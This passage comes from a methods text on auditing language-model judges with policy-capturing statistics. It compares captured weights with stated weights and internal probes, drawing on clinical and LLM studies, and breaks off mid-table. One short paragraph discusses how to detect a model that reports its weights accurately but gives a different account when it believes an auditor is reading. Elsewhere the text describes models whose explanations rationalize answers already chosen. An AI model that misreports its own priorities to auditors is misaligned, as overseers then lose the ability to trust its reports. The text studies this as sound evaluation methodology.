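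The design of the pairs can have the same effect. Dropping the pairs in which one patient is at least as good on every attribute, as recommended earlier, left attribute differences that correlated at −0.36. On the remaining pairs, the *G* of the two judges in the opening example drops from 0.64 to about 0.10. Comparing that figure with the clinical averages of 0.6 to 0.8 would make no sense, because those averages come from different tasks with different correlations.

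### Why very different weights predict almost equally well

Psychologists who wanted to predict outcomes noticed this insensitivity long ago and welcomed it. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) summarises a comparison by Dawes and Bernard Corrigan of several ways to choose weights. For each task they drew 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only the signs so that each attribute counted in the right direction. The figures are correlations with the true outcomes.

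| Task | Weights captured from judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights, new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
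| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the captured weights every time, and random weights did about as well as the captured ones. Dawes describes the best weights as lying on a "flat maximum", meaning that weights some distance away predict almost as accurately. His example is *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y*, which correlate at 0.80 when *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated. He adds that the result seems to hold as long as the attributes don't correlate negatively. When *X* and *Y* correlate at −0.5, the two sums correlate at only 0.50.

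Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, worked out the cost of using the wrong weights. If the attributes and the outcome are standardised and γ is the list of errors in the weights, the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions lose is

$$\text{loss}=\gamma^\top R\,\gamma$$

where *R* is the table of correlations among the attributes. With a single attribute the loss is just the squared error. An attribute that correlates 0.9 with the outcome has a best weight of 0.9, but any weight from 0.8 to 1.0 costs at most 1 percent of the variance.

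Wainer then calculated the expected loss from giving every attribute a weight of 0.5 when the true weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75. For *k* uncorrelated attributes he gives *k*/96, but his integral leaves out the density of the uniform distribution, and the correct figure is *k*/48. With three attributes, the true weights explain 81 percent of the variance on average, and equal weights explain about 6 percentage points less. That loss is still small, given that equal weights don't have to be estimated.

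If two sets of weights give nearly the same predictions, someone who only needs the predictions can use either. A hospital forecasting which patients will deteriorate, for example, could use either set. Wainer limits his advice to people "interested solely in prediction".

An auditor of values instead needs to know how the two policies judge pairs in which urgency and benefit conflict, because those pairs reveal priorities. Two policies that agree on 87 pairs in 100 may still disagree on most of these. The agreement also depends on the current mix of patients. If the clinic starts to receive many urgent patients who would benefit little, a *G* of 0.92 can fall sharply even though neither judge has changed.

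Insensitivity to weights can still help settle a dispute about values, as in a case Dawes recounts. In the 1970s, Denver officials and civil liberties groups disagreed about which bullets the police should carry. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on three qualities: stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The two risks turned out to be almost perfectly correlated, so it hardly mattered how anyone divided the weight between them. The city adopted a bullet that stopped people better than the old one and was less likely to injure them. But we can infer almost nothing from the choice about how much the officials valued a bystander's safety compared with a suspect's, because that would have required a bullet that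 was dangerous to one and not to the other.

### Language models and glucose records

The glycaemic control study mentioned in the opening section shows the same problem in a medical evaluation of language models. Chandak, Healey and colleagues created synthetic patients with type 1 diabetes, covering three kinds of insulin therapy. They showed five commercial models summary statistics from continuous glucose monitors, two patients at a time, and asked which patient had better control. They then used each model's choices to calculate a percentile rank for every patient.

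They compared the ranks with two standards. Time in range is the share of the day a patient spends at acceptable glucose levels, so an hour too low counts the same as an hour too high. The Glycemia Risk Index distinguishes between the two, and was itself built by a method close to policy capturing. According to *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, the index's developers had 330 clinicians rank two-week glucose records from 225 adults, then used regression to predict the rankings from seven standard measurements. The index summarises clinicians' opinions, and how well it predicts long-term complications is less certain.

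Newer models' rankings correlated more strongly with the index than older models' did, for all three kinds of therapy. The researchers found the disagreements over mildly low and mildly high glucose when they perturbed the profiles. On their own, the correlations look like steady progress towards expert opinion.

Data from real patients show how much a correlation with this index could hide. *From data to insights* describes the index as a weighted sum of a low-glucose component and a high-glucose component. *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index in adults* gives the average and standard deviation of each component in a trial of people with type 1 diabetes. Weights of 3.0 for low glucose and 1.6 for high glucose reproduce the trial's average scores to within half a point.

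| While using a continuous monitor | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-glucose component | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| High-glucose component | 31.7 | 13.6 |
| Whole index | 57.7 | 19.3 |

A point of the low-glucose component counts almost twice as much as a point of the high-glucose component, which is reasonable because a severe low can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness within minutes. But the high-glucose component varies five times as much between patients. The index's standard deviation implies that the two components correlate at about −0.48, as expected if patients who spend more time with high glucose spend less time with low glucose.

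With these figures, the formula gives the *G* between the index and any other set of weights. A judge who gave low glucose no weight would have a *G* of 0.93, and one who treated it as a benefit, with a weight of −3.0 instead of 3.0, would have a *G* of 0.81. No clinician would accept the second policy, yet its *G* is about the same as the average Karelaia and Hogarth found for human judges across all tasks.

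### Attributes that seldom vary

The low-glucose component has little influence on *G* because it varies little. An attribute that is the same for both patients in nearly every pair has even less, however serious it is, just as the rule about severe disability in the previous section barely affected *R*. Suppose a model has exactly the expert's weights and adds a weight of *v* on one attribute that the expert ignores. If that attribute has variance *s*² and doesn't correlate with the others, and *V* is the variance of the expert's weighted sum, then

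$$G=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v^2s^2/V}}$$

The clinician from the opening example has weights of 3, 1 and 1 on attributes whose differences have a variance of 1, so *V* is 11. The model subtracts 5 points from any patient who is a prisoner. In 2 pairs out of 100, exactly one of the patients is a prisoner, so the difference on this attribute has a variance of 0.02. *G* is then 0.98.

In the pairs that include a prisoner, the clinician would choose the prisoner half the time. The model would do so only when the prisoner was ahead by more than 5 points on everything else, which happens in 7 percent of these pairs. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would make the estimate of *G* more precise but would not lower it.

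### Weights over 87 attributes

The largest study of model judges' weights so far, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is about the quality of written answers, not medicine. It collected 50,013 pairs of responses to the same query from 17 public sources and had 21 language models choose the better response in each pair. Separately, each model compared the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, empathy, verbosity and harmfulness, with the responses presented in both orders. These attribute comparisons took 182.7 million calls, and a comparison counted only if the model gave the same answer in both orders.

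The researchers then fitted a logistic regression for each judge, predicting its overall choices from its own attribute readings. They left two small models out of the main analysis because of severe position bias. The weights of the other 19 were very stable, with split-half reliability between 0.91 and 0.99. The weights varied much more between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. In a simulation where every judge had the same true weights, the average correlation was 0.94, so estimation error explains only a little of the difference between judges.

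Judges might also seem to have different weights because they read the responses differently. To rule this out, Cao and colleagues refitted every judge on one shared set of readings, taken from the majority. The average correlation between judges was then 0.58, and the regressions predicted their choices about as well as before. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to a correct final answer, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to a correct answer.

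When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86 percent of the attribute readings. That figure is inflated because it covers only the readings that both judges gave consistently in both orders. With a single reading per attribute, judges agreed on attributes 77 percent of the time, the same rate as for winners.

Cao and colleagues also replaced each judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B while keeping the judge's own readings. The regression's accuracy in predicting choices fell only from 82.2 to 79.9 percent. Evidently, one judge's weights can predict another's choices nearly as well as that judge's own weights, even when the two sets correlate at about 0.6. This matches Dawes's result for psychologists.

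Another part of the study supports the same conclusion. For four judges, the researchers fitted weights to reference labels (human, AI or benchmark verdicts on which response was better), using either all 87 attributes or only six. The six-attribute weights had a cosine of 0.57 to 0.60 with the full set, but matched only 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points fewer labels. Giving Qwen3.5-4B a written rubric with the six attributes even raised its accuracy by 3 points while its cosine with the target weights fell from 0.59 to 0.54.

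Weights mattered far more when the attributes conflicted. Fitting new weights to each source's labels raised the 21 judges' average accuracy from 66.5 to 72.0 percent. The published averages imply a gain of nearly 30 points on one source, RM-Bench, and 4 points on the other 16. For RM-Bench, the researchers had sampled pairs whose better response was plain and whose worse response was long and heavily formatted. A judge that rewards length can do well where good answers tend to be long, but the same weights fail badly when length and quality no longer go together.

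Harmfulness had the largest average weight of all 87 attributes, more than five times a judge's typical weight. Judges also disagreed more about its weight than about that of strategy quality, with standard deviations of 2.5 and 1.9 typical weights. But they gave consistent readings on harmfulness in only 13 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent for strategy quality. If neither attribute correlated with the rest, the disagreement over strategy quality would contribute 2.6 times as much as the disagreement over harmfulness to the variance of the difference between two judges' predictions. An overall measure of similarity would therefore mostly reflect the disagreement over strategy quality, which is the less serious of the two.

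### Finding the differences that *G* hides

**Put an interval on each weight.** Correlated attributes make *G* insensitive to the weights and also make the weights themselves harder to estimate. Suppose the expert's logistic coefficients are 1.6 for urgency and 0.4 for benefit, and 90 uncorrelated pairs would give each a standard error of 0.26. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard errors rise to 0.43. The errors also offset each other, so the data determine the total of the two coefficients fairly well and their difference poorly:

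| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1.6 | 0.75 to 2.45 |
| Benefit | 0.4 | −0.45 to 1.25 |
| Urgency plus benefit | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Urgency minus benefit | 1.2 | −0.4 to 2.8 |

These data can't show that the expert puts urgency first, even though almost any sensible judge would have a high *G* with the expert. Comparing priorities requires an interval on the difference between the weights, which must account for how their errors offset each other. A simple way to get this interval is to resample the pairs with replacement many times, keeping all repeats of a pair together, and refit the regression each time.

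A wide interval, such as −3 to 3, also shows that an attribute may seem unused only because there were too few cases.

**It helps to calculate *G* for more than one population.** Once researchers have both sets of weights, they can calculate *G* for any pattern of correlations without collecting new judgments. Studies can usefully report *G* for the pairs they used, for the patients the model will be used for, and for uncorrelated attributes. The calculation assumes that the judges would keep the same weights when the correlations change. The evidence on factorial and representative designs is mixed, so this assumption may not hold.

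**Pairs on which the policies disagree can test whether the difference in weights is real.** Earlier sections explained how to include such pairs in the original design, but the fitted weights make it possible to choose them much more precisely. In the example with reversed priorities, suppose patient A is one point more urgent and patient B would benefit more. The expert should choose A until the gap in benefit reaches 4 points, while the model should switch to B at a quarter of a point. The two judges should therefore disagree on almost every new pair with a gap between those limits. If they mostly agree, the difference in their fitted weights probably came from the correlation between attributes.

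With many attributes, it is easier to search existing cases for disagreements. Cao and colleagues selected the 11,524 pairs on which at least a third of the judges who gave a clear verdict chose the less popular response. On these pairs, judges agreed with each other 50 percent of the time on average, compared with 74 percent overall. Selecting pairs by the judges' choices also includes some accidental disagreements, so a researcher who wants to confirm a difference in policy should collect fresh answers to the selected pairs.

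Some attributes should have no weight, such as nationality in a loan decision or, in most clinics, being a prisoner. Regression is a poor way to check this, because 90 ordinary pairs would include only about two with a prisoner. A better test shows the judge 100 pairs twice each, with patient A as the prisoner in one version, patient B in the other, and everything else unchanged. A consistent judge who ignores the attribute will make the same choice both times. The model that deducts 5 points would change its choice in about 87 of the 100 pairs, even though its *G* with the clinician is 0.98.

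The researcher should compare this rate with how often the model changes its choice on exact repeats. If a model whose choices are steady on repeats changes its choice on none of the 100 pairs, the true rate on pairs like these is probably below 3 percent. Many of the pairs should be nearly tied on everything else, since a small penalty changes only close calls.

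## Comparing captured weights with stated and internally represented knowledge

A language model might correctly identify the more urgent of two patients and name urgency as its top priority, yet still give the appointment to the patient with longer to live. The information the model holds, the policy it states and the policy its choices follow can therefore differ, though people would call all three knowledge about urgency. *G* compares the expert's policy only with the one the model's choices follow, so a low *G* can't show whether the model misread the patients, misdescribes its own priorities or openly holds different ones.

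### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists usually test self-knowledge by asking judges, after the last case, to divide 100 points among the attributes, and then comparing the points with the captured weights. Harries (1995) reviewed the results in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* and found that judges had moderate insight into their own weights. In two studies by Reilly and Doherty, the average correlation between stated and captured weights ranged from 0.20, for students assessing jobs, to about 0.73, for students assessing possible room-mates. Stated weights also predicted decisions less well than captured weights did, even on new cases.

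Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded in 1971 that people tend to overstate the importance of minor attributes and understate that of the few major ones. In a 1970 study of 131 students, 98 percent said they had used all four attributes, but the regressions showed this for only 26 percent. Stated weights are therefore too even, and sometimes they predict decisions less well than equal weights do. This was the case for 49 of 89 physicians assessing rheumatoid arthritis.

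How people are asked to state their weights seems to matter little. In 1975 Cook and Stewart tried seven methods, including rating attributes and comparing them two at a time. With three attributes, the stated weights explained 72 to 76 percent of the variance in the judgments, compared with 79 to 83 percent for the captured weights. With seven attributes, the stated weights explained 49 to 58 percent and the captured weights 67 to 76 percent.

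### Prescribing for high cholesterol

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, asked general practitioners around Plymouth how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Each doctor judged the same 130 invented patients, described by 13 almost uncorrelated cues. Afterwards the doctors rated each cue's influence from 0 to 10. The researchers obtained usable judgments from 33 doctors and ratings from 34.

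| Cue | Doctors who said it counted | Doctors with a significant weight | Median stated rating | Mean captured weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Diabetes | 31 | 22 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |
| Hypertension | 32 | 8 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |

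By these counts, doctors claimed to use about ten of the 13 cues on average, but only about four had significant weights. Part of the gap comes from the significance test, which would miss a true weight of 0.10 about two times in three if the regression explained half of the variance in a doctor's judgments. But the test can't explain why family history got a higher rating than the patient's attitude, which had almost three times the captured weight. When doctors said they had ignored a cue, they usually had, so their denials were more reliable than their claims.

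The misstatements would lower *G* only slightly. The cues were nearly uncorrelated, so the cosine formula gives a *G* of roughly 0.85 between a policy built from the median ratings and one built from the mean captured weights. Individual doctors' captured weights may have differed more from their own ratings than these averages suggest.

Doctors brought moral views into their decisions about smokers. Nineteen said they were less likely to prescribe to smokers, and 11 had a significant negative weight for smoking. Some thought smoking was so dangerous that treating cholesterol would be a waste. Others hoped that withholding the drug would make the patient stop smoking, or saw no reason to help people who wouldn't help themselves. The captured weight doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so a researcher who wants to know why a judge penalises smokers still has to ask the judge.

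### Recognising a policy and remembering what one looked at

Perhaps judges know their policies but find it hard to put numbers on them. Reilly and Doherty tested this by showing students a set of captured policies, and the students picked out their own far more often than they would have by chance. Harries points out that such results are hard to interpret because they depend on how similar the policies are. A student with one very unusual priority could recognize the right policy from that priority alone.

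In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British general practitioners tried to pick out their own policies from among those of their colleagues. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had captured. If they had known their captured policies and only struggled with the rating scale, they should have recognised the captured ones more easily than the stated ones.

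In a second experiment, 30 doctors chose which pieces of information to look at before each decision. The importance they assigned to each piece corresponded to how often they had looked at it, but not to how much it had affected their decisions. A doctor who checks every patient's family history will remember checking it, and may not notice that it rarely changes the prescription.

Harries found that doctors' stated policies agreed with one another more than their captured policies did, so a panel that only listed its priorities would appear to agree more than it does when deciding cases. The clinician who serves as the standard in a triage study should therefore judge cases, even though filling in a questionnaire would be much quicker.

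### When the question or the coding is at fault

Stated and captured weights can also differ because the judge and the researcher mean different things by a weight. Suppose a clinician gives a weight of 3 to each point of urgency and 1 to each point of benefit, in pairs where urgency differs by at most 2 points and benefit by up to 8. Urgency can then shift the total by up to 6 and benefit by up to 8. If the clinician says that urgency matters most, this is true per point but not over the range of these pairs. A question asking for stated weights should therefore give each attribute's range, and the researcher should multiply each captured weight by that attribute's range before comparing.

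How an attribute is coded can also create a gap between stated and captured weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with the weights behind their ratings. When the researchers described each AI model by how other participants perceived it, people who said they valued an attribute more gave relatively higher ratings to models that were strong on it. The link was much weaker when they used proxies for the attributes (95 percent interval for the difference, 0.16 to 1.12). With only the proxies, the researchers could easily have concluded that people don't know what they want.

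### Training language models to report their weights

Nobody knows the true weights behind a person's judgments. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by training known weights into two older language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They set up 100 decision makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, each facing a different kind of choice with five attributes. They drew a target weight for every attribute at random between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

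The researchers fine-tuned each model on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all, without including the weights in the training data. Each model then made 50 new choices for every character, and the researchers used logistic regression on these choices to estimate the weights it had learned. The estimates correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

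To get the stated weights, the researchers showed the model more pairs and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it output a choice. They asked ten times per character, each time in a separate conversation, and averaged the answers. Because the model couldn't see any of its choices, it couldn't infer its weights from them.

| Correlation between reported and learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
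|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the preference training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After the preference training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that common sense couldn't have produced the reports. For the last row, the researchers trained each model on the correct weights of 50 characters and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the halves. They used the target weights as the correct answers, so a model couldn't improve just by learning to report its common-sense departures from them.

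Estimation error in the learned weights can't have made the model's insight look much worse than it is. GPT-4o's learned weights correlated 0.84 with the targets, so removing the error could raise the correlation between reported and learned weights from 0.54 to at most 0.54/0.84, or 0.64. If we treat the correlations as values of *G*, choices calculated from the reported weights would differ from the model's own on about 32 percent of random pairs before the report training and 24 percent after it.

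The correlations are weaker evidence of quantitative self-knowledge than they seem. Weights spread evenly between −100 and +100 correlate 0.87 with their own signs, so a model that knew whether Macbeth wanted high or low ceilings, but not how much he cared, could have scored higher than either model did. Correlating the weights' absolute values would test whether the models also knew the sizes, and Plunkett and colleagues have published their data. Clinicians mostly misjudge the sizes of their weights, so the results for models and clinicians aren't directly comparable. Plunkett and colleagues put the best human correlation at about 0.80, although Harries cites a study in which group averages ranged from 0.76 to 0.86.

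In a third experiment, the models made choices for 100 characters who had not appeared in the training, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. The weights now came from the models' existing representations of what each character would want. Training on accurate reports for the original characters raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This shows that the training carries over to weights nobody installed, but not how. A model's choices and reports could draw on the same general beliefs about cereal. The models may also have learned to use the scale properly, for instance by giving noise a negative weight instead of a high positive one to show that it matters. Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models introspect, since fine-tuning on choices might also teach them to describe those choices correctly.

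The experiments also did not test whether the skill extends beyond choices between options with listed attributes. The characters' preferences about condos and cereal also differ greatly from a model's own priorities between patients, where training may have taught it what a good answer sounds like. For now, a model's stated weights are best used to suggest attributes and interactions for the researcher to test with pairs.

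### Identifying a cue without using it

An attribute may have a low captured weight because the judge never noticed it or because the judge noticed it but gave it little weight. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, built a benchmark of 500 scenarios to separate these explanations. In its main test, two sources disagree about a fact, and one has been right more often in the past. The researchers ask the model in one conversation which source has the better record, and in another which report it supports. They then swap the two records and measure how far the model's choices move towards the source that now has the better record.

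| Model | Identifies the better record | Shift in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

All six models could identify the better source almost perfectly, but the effect on their choices ranged from nothing to a complete reversal. A small shift doesn't make a model a worse judge in general. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether reports rested on independent evidence (70.2 points), which GPT-6 Sol almost ignored (0.7 points). No official right answer exists for which report the model should support, although ignoring a source's record altogether is hard to defend.

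The direct question mentions the records, but the choice question doesn't. The direct question therefore shows that a model can extract the information when asked, but not that it did so when choosing. Attention does seem to matter, since restating the facts made choices more sensitive to the records in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Adding a principle for weighing the evidence raised the effect by 39.2 and 47.2 points compared with a structured list of the evidence alone. But adding such a principle changes the policy under study, so it doesn't belong in the prompt used to measure the model's usual weights.

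Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, found a similar gap between models' choices and the models' own estimates. They asked ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. The models would have been right more often if they had chosen by comparing their own two estimates.

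Superficial features explained much of the difference. Every model's choices depended partly on which item came first, how well known each item was and how closely its name was associated with words such as "longest". Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. For the smallest models, a regression on these three features predicted the choices better than the models' own estimates did. The largest models' choices followed their estimates more, especially when those estimates were accurate.

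These models are small by current standards, but the result affects how researchers code cases. The study of 87 attributes in the previous section predicted each judge's choices from that judge's own readings of the attributes. The reading a model gives when asked may differ from the one it used when choosing, in which case a regression would understate the attribute's weight.

Letting the Qwen models reason before answering made their choices 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate and brought those choices closer to the models' own estimates by about the same amount. But when Lehmann and colleagues read some of the reasoning, they found many cases in which the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. Researchers should also be careful about inferring a policy from the values a model mentions in its explanations, such as those in ValuePrism's free-text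 replies.

### Laubrock's two lenses

A psychologist studying a person sees only the case and the judgment, but a researcher studying an open-weight model can also record the activity inside the network. Laubrock used this access to split the judge's side of Brunswik's diagram into two lenses. In the first, the model encodes the cues of a text in its internal activations. In the second, it reads an answer out of those activations. A wrong answer can then occur because the model never encoded the relevant information or because it encoded the information but misread it.

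He used *probes* to measure what the models represent internally. A probe is a simple regression that predicts the truth from a model's activations. The researcher fits it on some texts and tests it on others. If it predicts well on the new texts, the activations contain the information. He compared the probes with the answers of six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after *post-training*, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

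The main task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. On 300 short chat messages, the typical probe had an AUC of about 0.83. The models' answers were far worse, and Laubrock used the lens model equation to find out why. He described each message by 34 properties, such as word length and sentence structure, and fitted one regression to the true authorship and another to the model's answers. Because this task has correct answers, *G* here compares the model with the truth.

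| Model after post-training | *G* | AUC of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.49 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.58 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.61 | 0.29 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (first stage) | −0.57 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 2 7B (first stage) | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The AUCs are converted from Laubrock's sensitivity scores. Most of the models used the cues the wrong way round, treating long words, adjectives, nouns and difficult prose as signs of AI, although the human messages in these chats contained more long words and adjectives. The models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing, but Laubrock couldn't test this directly. Qwen3 already had a *G* of −0.53 before post-training, while the other base models were between −0.28 and −0.04.

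The probes had a *G* between 0.69 and 0.78, but Laubrock notes that this is expected, since he trained them on the correct answers. A classifier that only counted words did slightly better than the typical probe, with an AUC of 0.89. A successful probe therefore shows only that the network retains information about authorship in a form that a simple regression can use, not that the model understands authorship in any deeper sense.

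Laubrock ran the same analysis on 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them fake, using 15 properties. Post-training lowered the *G* of Gemma 3 4B from 0.83 to 0.26 and raised that of Qwen3 from 0.17 to 0.53, while the probes hardly changed. Even with a *G* of 0.83, Gemma's answers had an AUC of only about 0.62. Like the other base models, it tended to judge positive reviews genuine and negative ones fake. *G* couldn't reflect this because he had adjusted the properties to remove differences between positive and negative reviews.

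### Testing whether the answer was misread

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Laubrock therefore copied activations from one version of a model into another to see whether the answers changed. He tested this most fully with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The probes identified the true statements perfectly in all six base models, but the AUC of the models' own answers was only about 0.71 for the OLMo 2 base model and about 0.27 for the Apertus base model. After the first stage of post-training, both were close to 1.

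Laubrock replaced the base model's activations halfway through the network, at the words after the statement, with those of the post-trained model. This completely repaired the base model's answers. Replacing the activations for the statement itself at the same depth had no effect in Apertus and produced about a third of the repair in OLMo 2. This suggests that post-training had mainly changed how the models use their representation of the statement to produce an answer.

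The two lenses are not fully separate, though. A few layers earlier in OLMo 2, the statement's activations alone carried 82 percent of the repair. Post-training had also changed how the model encoded the statement, even though the probes were already perfect before post-training. A perfect probe therefore doesn't prove that the first lens works as the second one requires.

Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news articles to the training data of OLMo 2. The model then judged other news articles almost perfectly. On the chats, its AUC fell to about 0.34, although a probe could still identify their authors as well as before. Its answers on individual chats correlated 0.68 with the scores of a probe he had fitted on news in the original model. The model had learned to answer from the signs that distinguish AI news, and some of these signs indicate a human author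 in chats.

### From facts to values

Laubrock's three tasks and the river comparisons have right answers, and the benchmark of conflicting sources is also about what to believe. These studies show that language models can hold information without using it, which could also happen with a patient's urgency. Because none of them concerns priorities, they can't show that a model has good values that don't affect its answers.

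Probing for a clinician's policy would not settle this either. Suppose a probe can recover urgency, benefit and remaining life from the activations *h*, using a list of coefficients *p*ₖ for each attribute *x*ₖ. Then for any weights *w*ₖ,

$$\sum_k w_kx_k=\Big(\sum_k w_kp_k\Big)\cdot h$$

The right-hand side is itself a probe, so if the attributes can be decoded, so can every weighted sum of them, including the clinician's policy and its exact opposite. A probe that predicted the clinician's choices would show that the model had encoded the patients' attributes, but not whether it held the clinician's priorities.

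A more informative test is to ask the model, in separate conversations, which patient the clinician would choose, and to capture the weights behind those predictions. If *G* with the clinician is 0.95 for the predictions and 0.60 for the model's own choices, the model can apply the clinician's policy but doesn't by default. If both are 0.60, there is no evidence that the model knows the policy. The researcher has to leave the clinician's past choices out of the prompt, or the test will measure how well the model learns from examples.

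### What the combinations allow one to say

If the clinician gives urgency a large weight, the researcher can check whether the model can identify which patient's case is more urgent, whether its answers describe urgency as very important, and whether urgency affects its choices the way it affects the clinician's.

| Identifies urgency | Says it matters | Choices respond to it | What the researcher can say |
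|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model gives urgency a similar weight on these pairs and reports it correctly |
| Yes | No | Yes | It uses urgency but leaves it out of its account |
| Yes | Yes | No | It can read urgency and claims to use it, but its choices don't bear this out |
| Yes | No | No | It gives urgency little weight and reports this correctly |
| No | Yes | No | Its statement may be sincere or a stock answer, but it can't act on urgency that it can't read |
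| No | No | No | The low weight is not evidence about its priorities |
| No | Yes or no | Yes | The identification test is probably faulty, or its choices follow something correlated with urgency |

A low captured weight may mean that the model gives the attribute low priority, but it may also mean that the model can't identify the attribute or overlooked it when choosing. If the model can identify the attribute, restating it next to the question, without saying how much it should count, can help show whether the model overlooked it or gave it low priority. If the weight then rises sharply, the model had probably been overlooking the attribute.

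A model's false claim that it uses urgency isn't enough to show deception. The Plymouth doctors made the same kind of mistake about family history, apparently because they remembered looking at it. To show deception, a researcher would need evidence that the model could report its weights accurately but gave a different account in some situations, for example when told that an auditor would read the answer.

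Most results will not be a clear yes or no. A model might identify urgency in 90 percent of pairs, state a weight of 50 percent and have a captured weight of 30 percent, with an interval from 15 to 45. The researcher should calculate intervals for all three figures before choosing a row. Each attribute should also be checked separately, because a model can report its weight on urgency accurately and still misreport its weight on age.

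## Correcting the fault that the indices point to

When a language model disagrees with the expert, the remedy depends on the cause. The table lists the main patterns and what to try for each.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Low *G*, steady choices | The model has different weights | Teach it the expert's weights, if they are worth copying |
| High *G*, different answers on exact repeats | Noise | Average several answers or use a fitted formula |
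| High *G*, different answers when the order or wording changes | Presentation | Average over both orders and several wordings |
| High *G*, steady repeats, low agreement | An attribute missing from the regression, or a noisy expert | Search for the attribute, and have the expert judge the cases again |
| Low *G*, different answers on exact repeats | Noise, perhaps with different weights as well | Collect more answers, then estimate *G* again |

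Even when *G* is high and the model is steady, agreement can be low because the expert is noisy. In that case the model may need no correction. Suppose agreement is 0.60 and the clinician's retest correlation is 0.73, the value Kaufmann and colleagues assume for doctors. If the clinician scored every pair twice and the researcher averaged the scores, agreement would rise to about 0.65 without any change in the model.

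### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. If a model's scores have a retest correlation of *r*ₜₜ, the average of *m* scores agrees with the expert at

$$\frac{r_a}{\sqrt{r_{tt}+(1-r_{tt})/m}}$$

The erratic model from the earlier example had an *R*_M of 0.70 and an agreement of 0.53. If noise accounts for all the variation that its weighted sum does not explain, its retest correlation is 0.49. In that case, averaging five answers per pair raises agreement to 0.69 and averaging ten raises it to 0.72, but it cannot exceed 0.76. A model with the same initial agreement and a retest correlation of 0.98 could reach only 0.54, however many answers the researcher averaged.

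For either-or choices, the equivalent is a majority vote. With single answers, the erratic model from the opening section matches the clinician on 60 pairs in 100. The majority of 5 answers would match on 68, and the majority of 25 on 85. Half of the answers should be collected with the patients in one order and half in the other, so that position bias cancels out.

### Replacing the judge with a formula

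The other remedy for noise is *judgmental bootstrapping*, which replaces a judge with the linear model fitted to that judge's own decisions. (It has nothing to do with the statistical resampling method of the same name.) The formula applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency, so its agreement with the standard is *G* × *R*_E. Subtracting the judge's own agreement, as given by Tucker's equation, leaves the gain:

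$$G\,R_E\,(1-R_M)-C\sqrt{1-R_E^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_M^2}$$

The first term is the gain from removing the judge's inconsistency, and the second is the loss from discarding any valid reasoning that the weighted sum leaves out.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, measured both on real clinical judgments. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using the patients' scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses, then checked the psychologists and the formulas against those diagnoses.

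| | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
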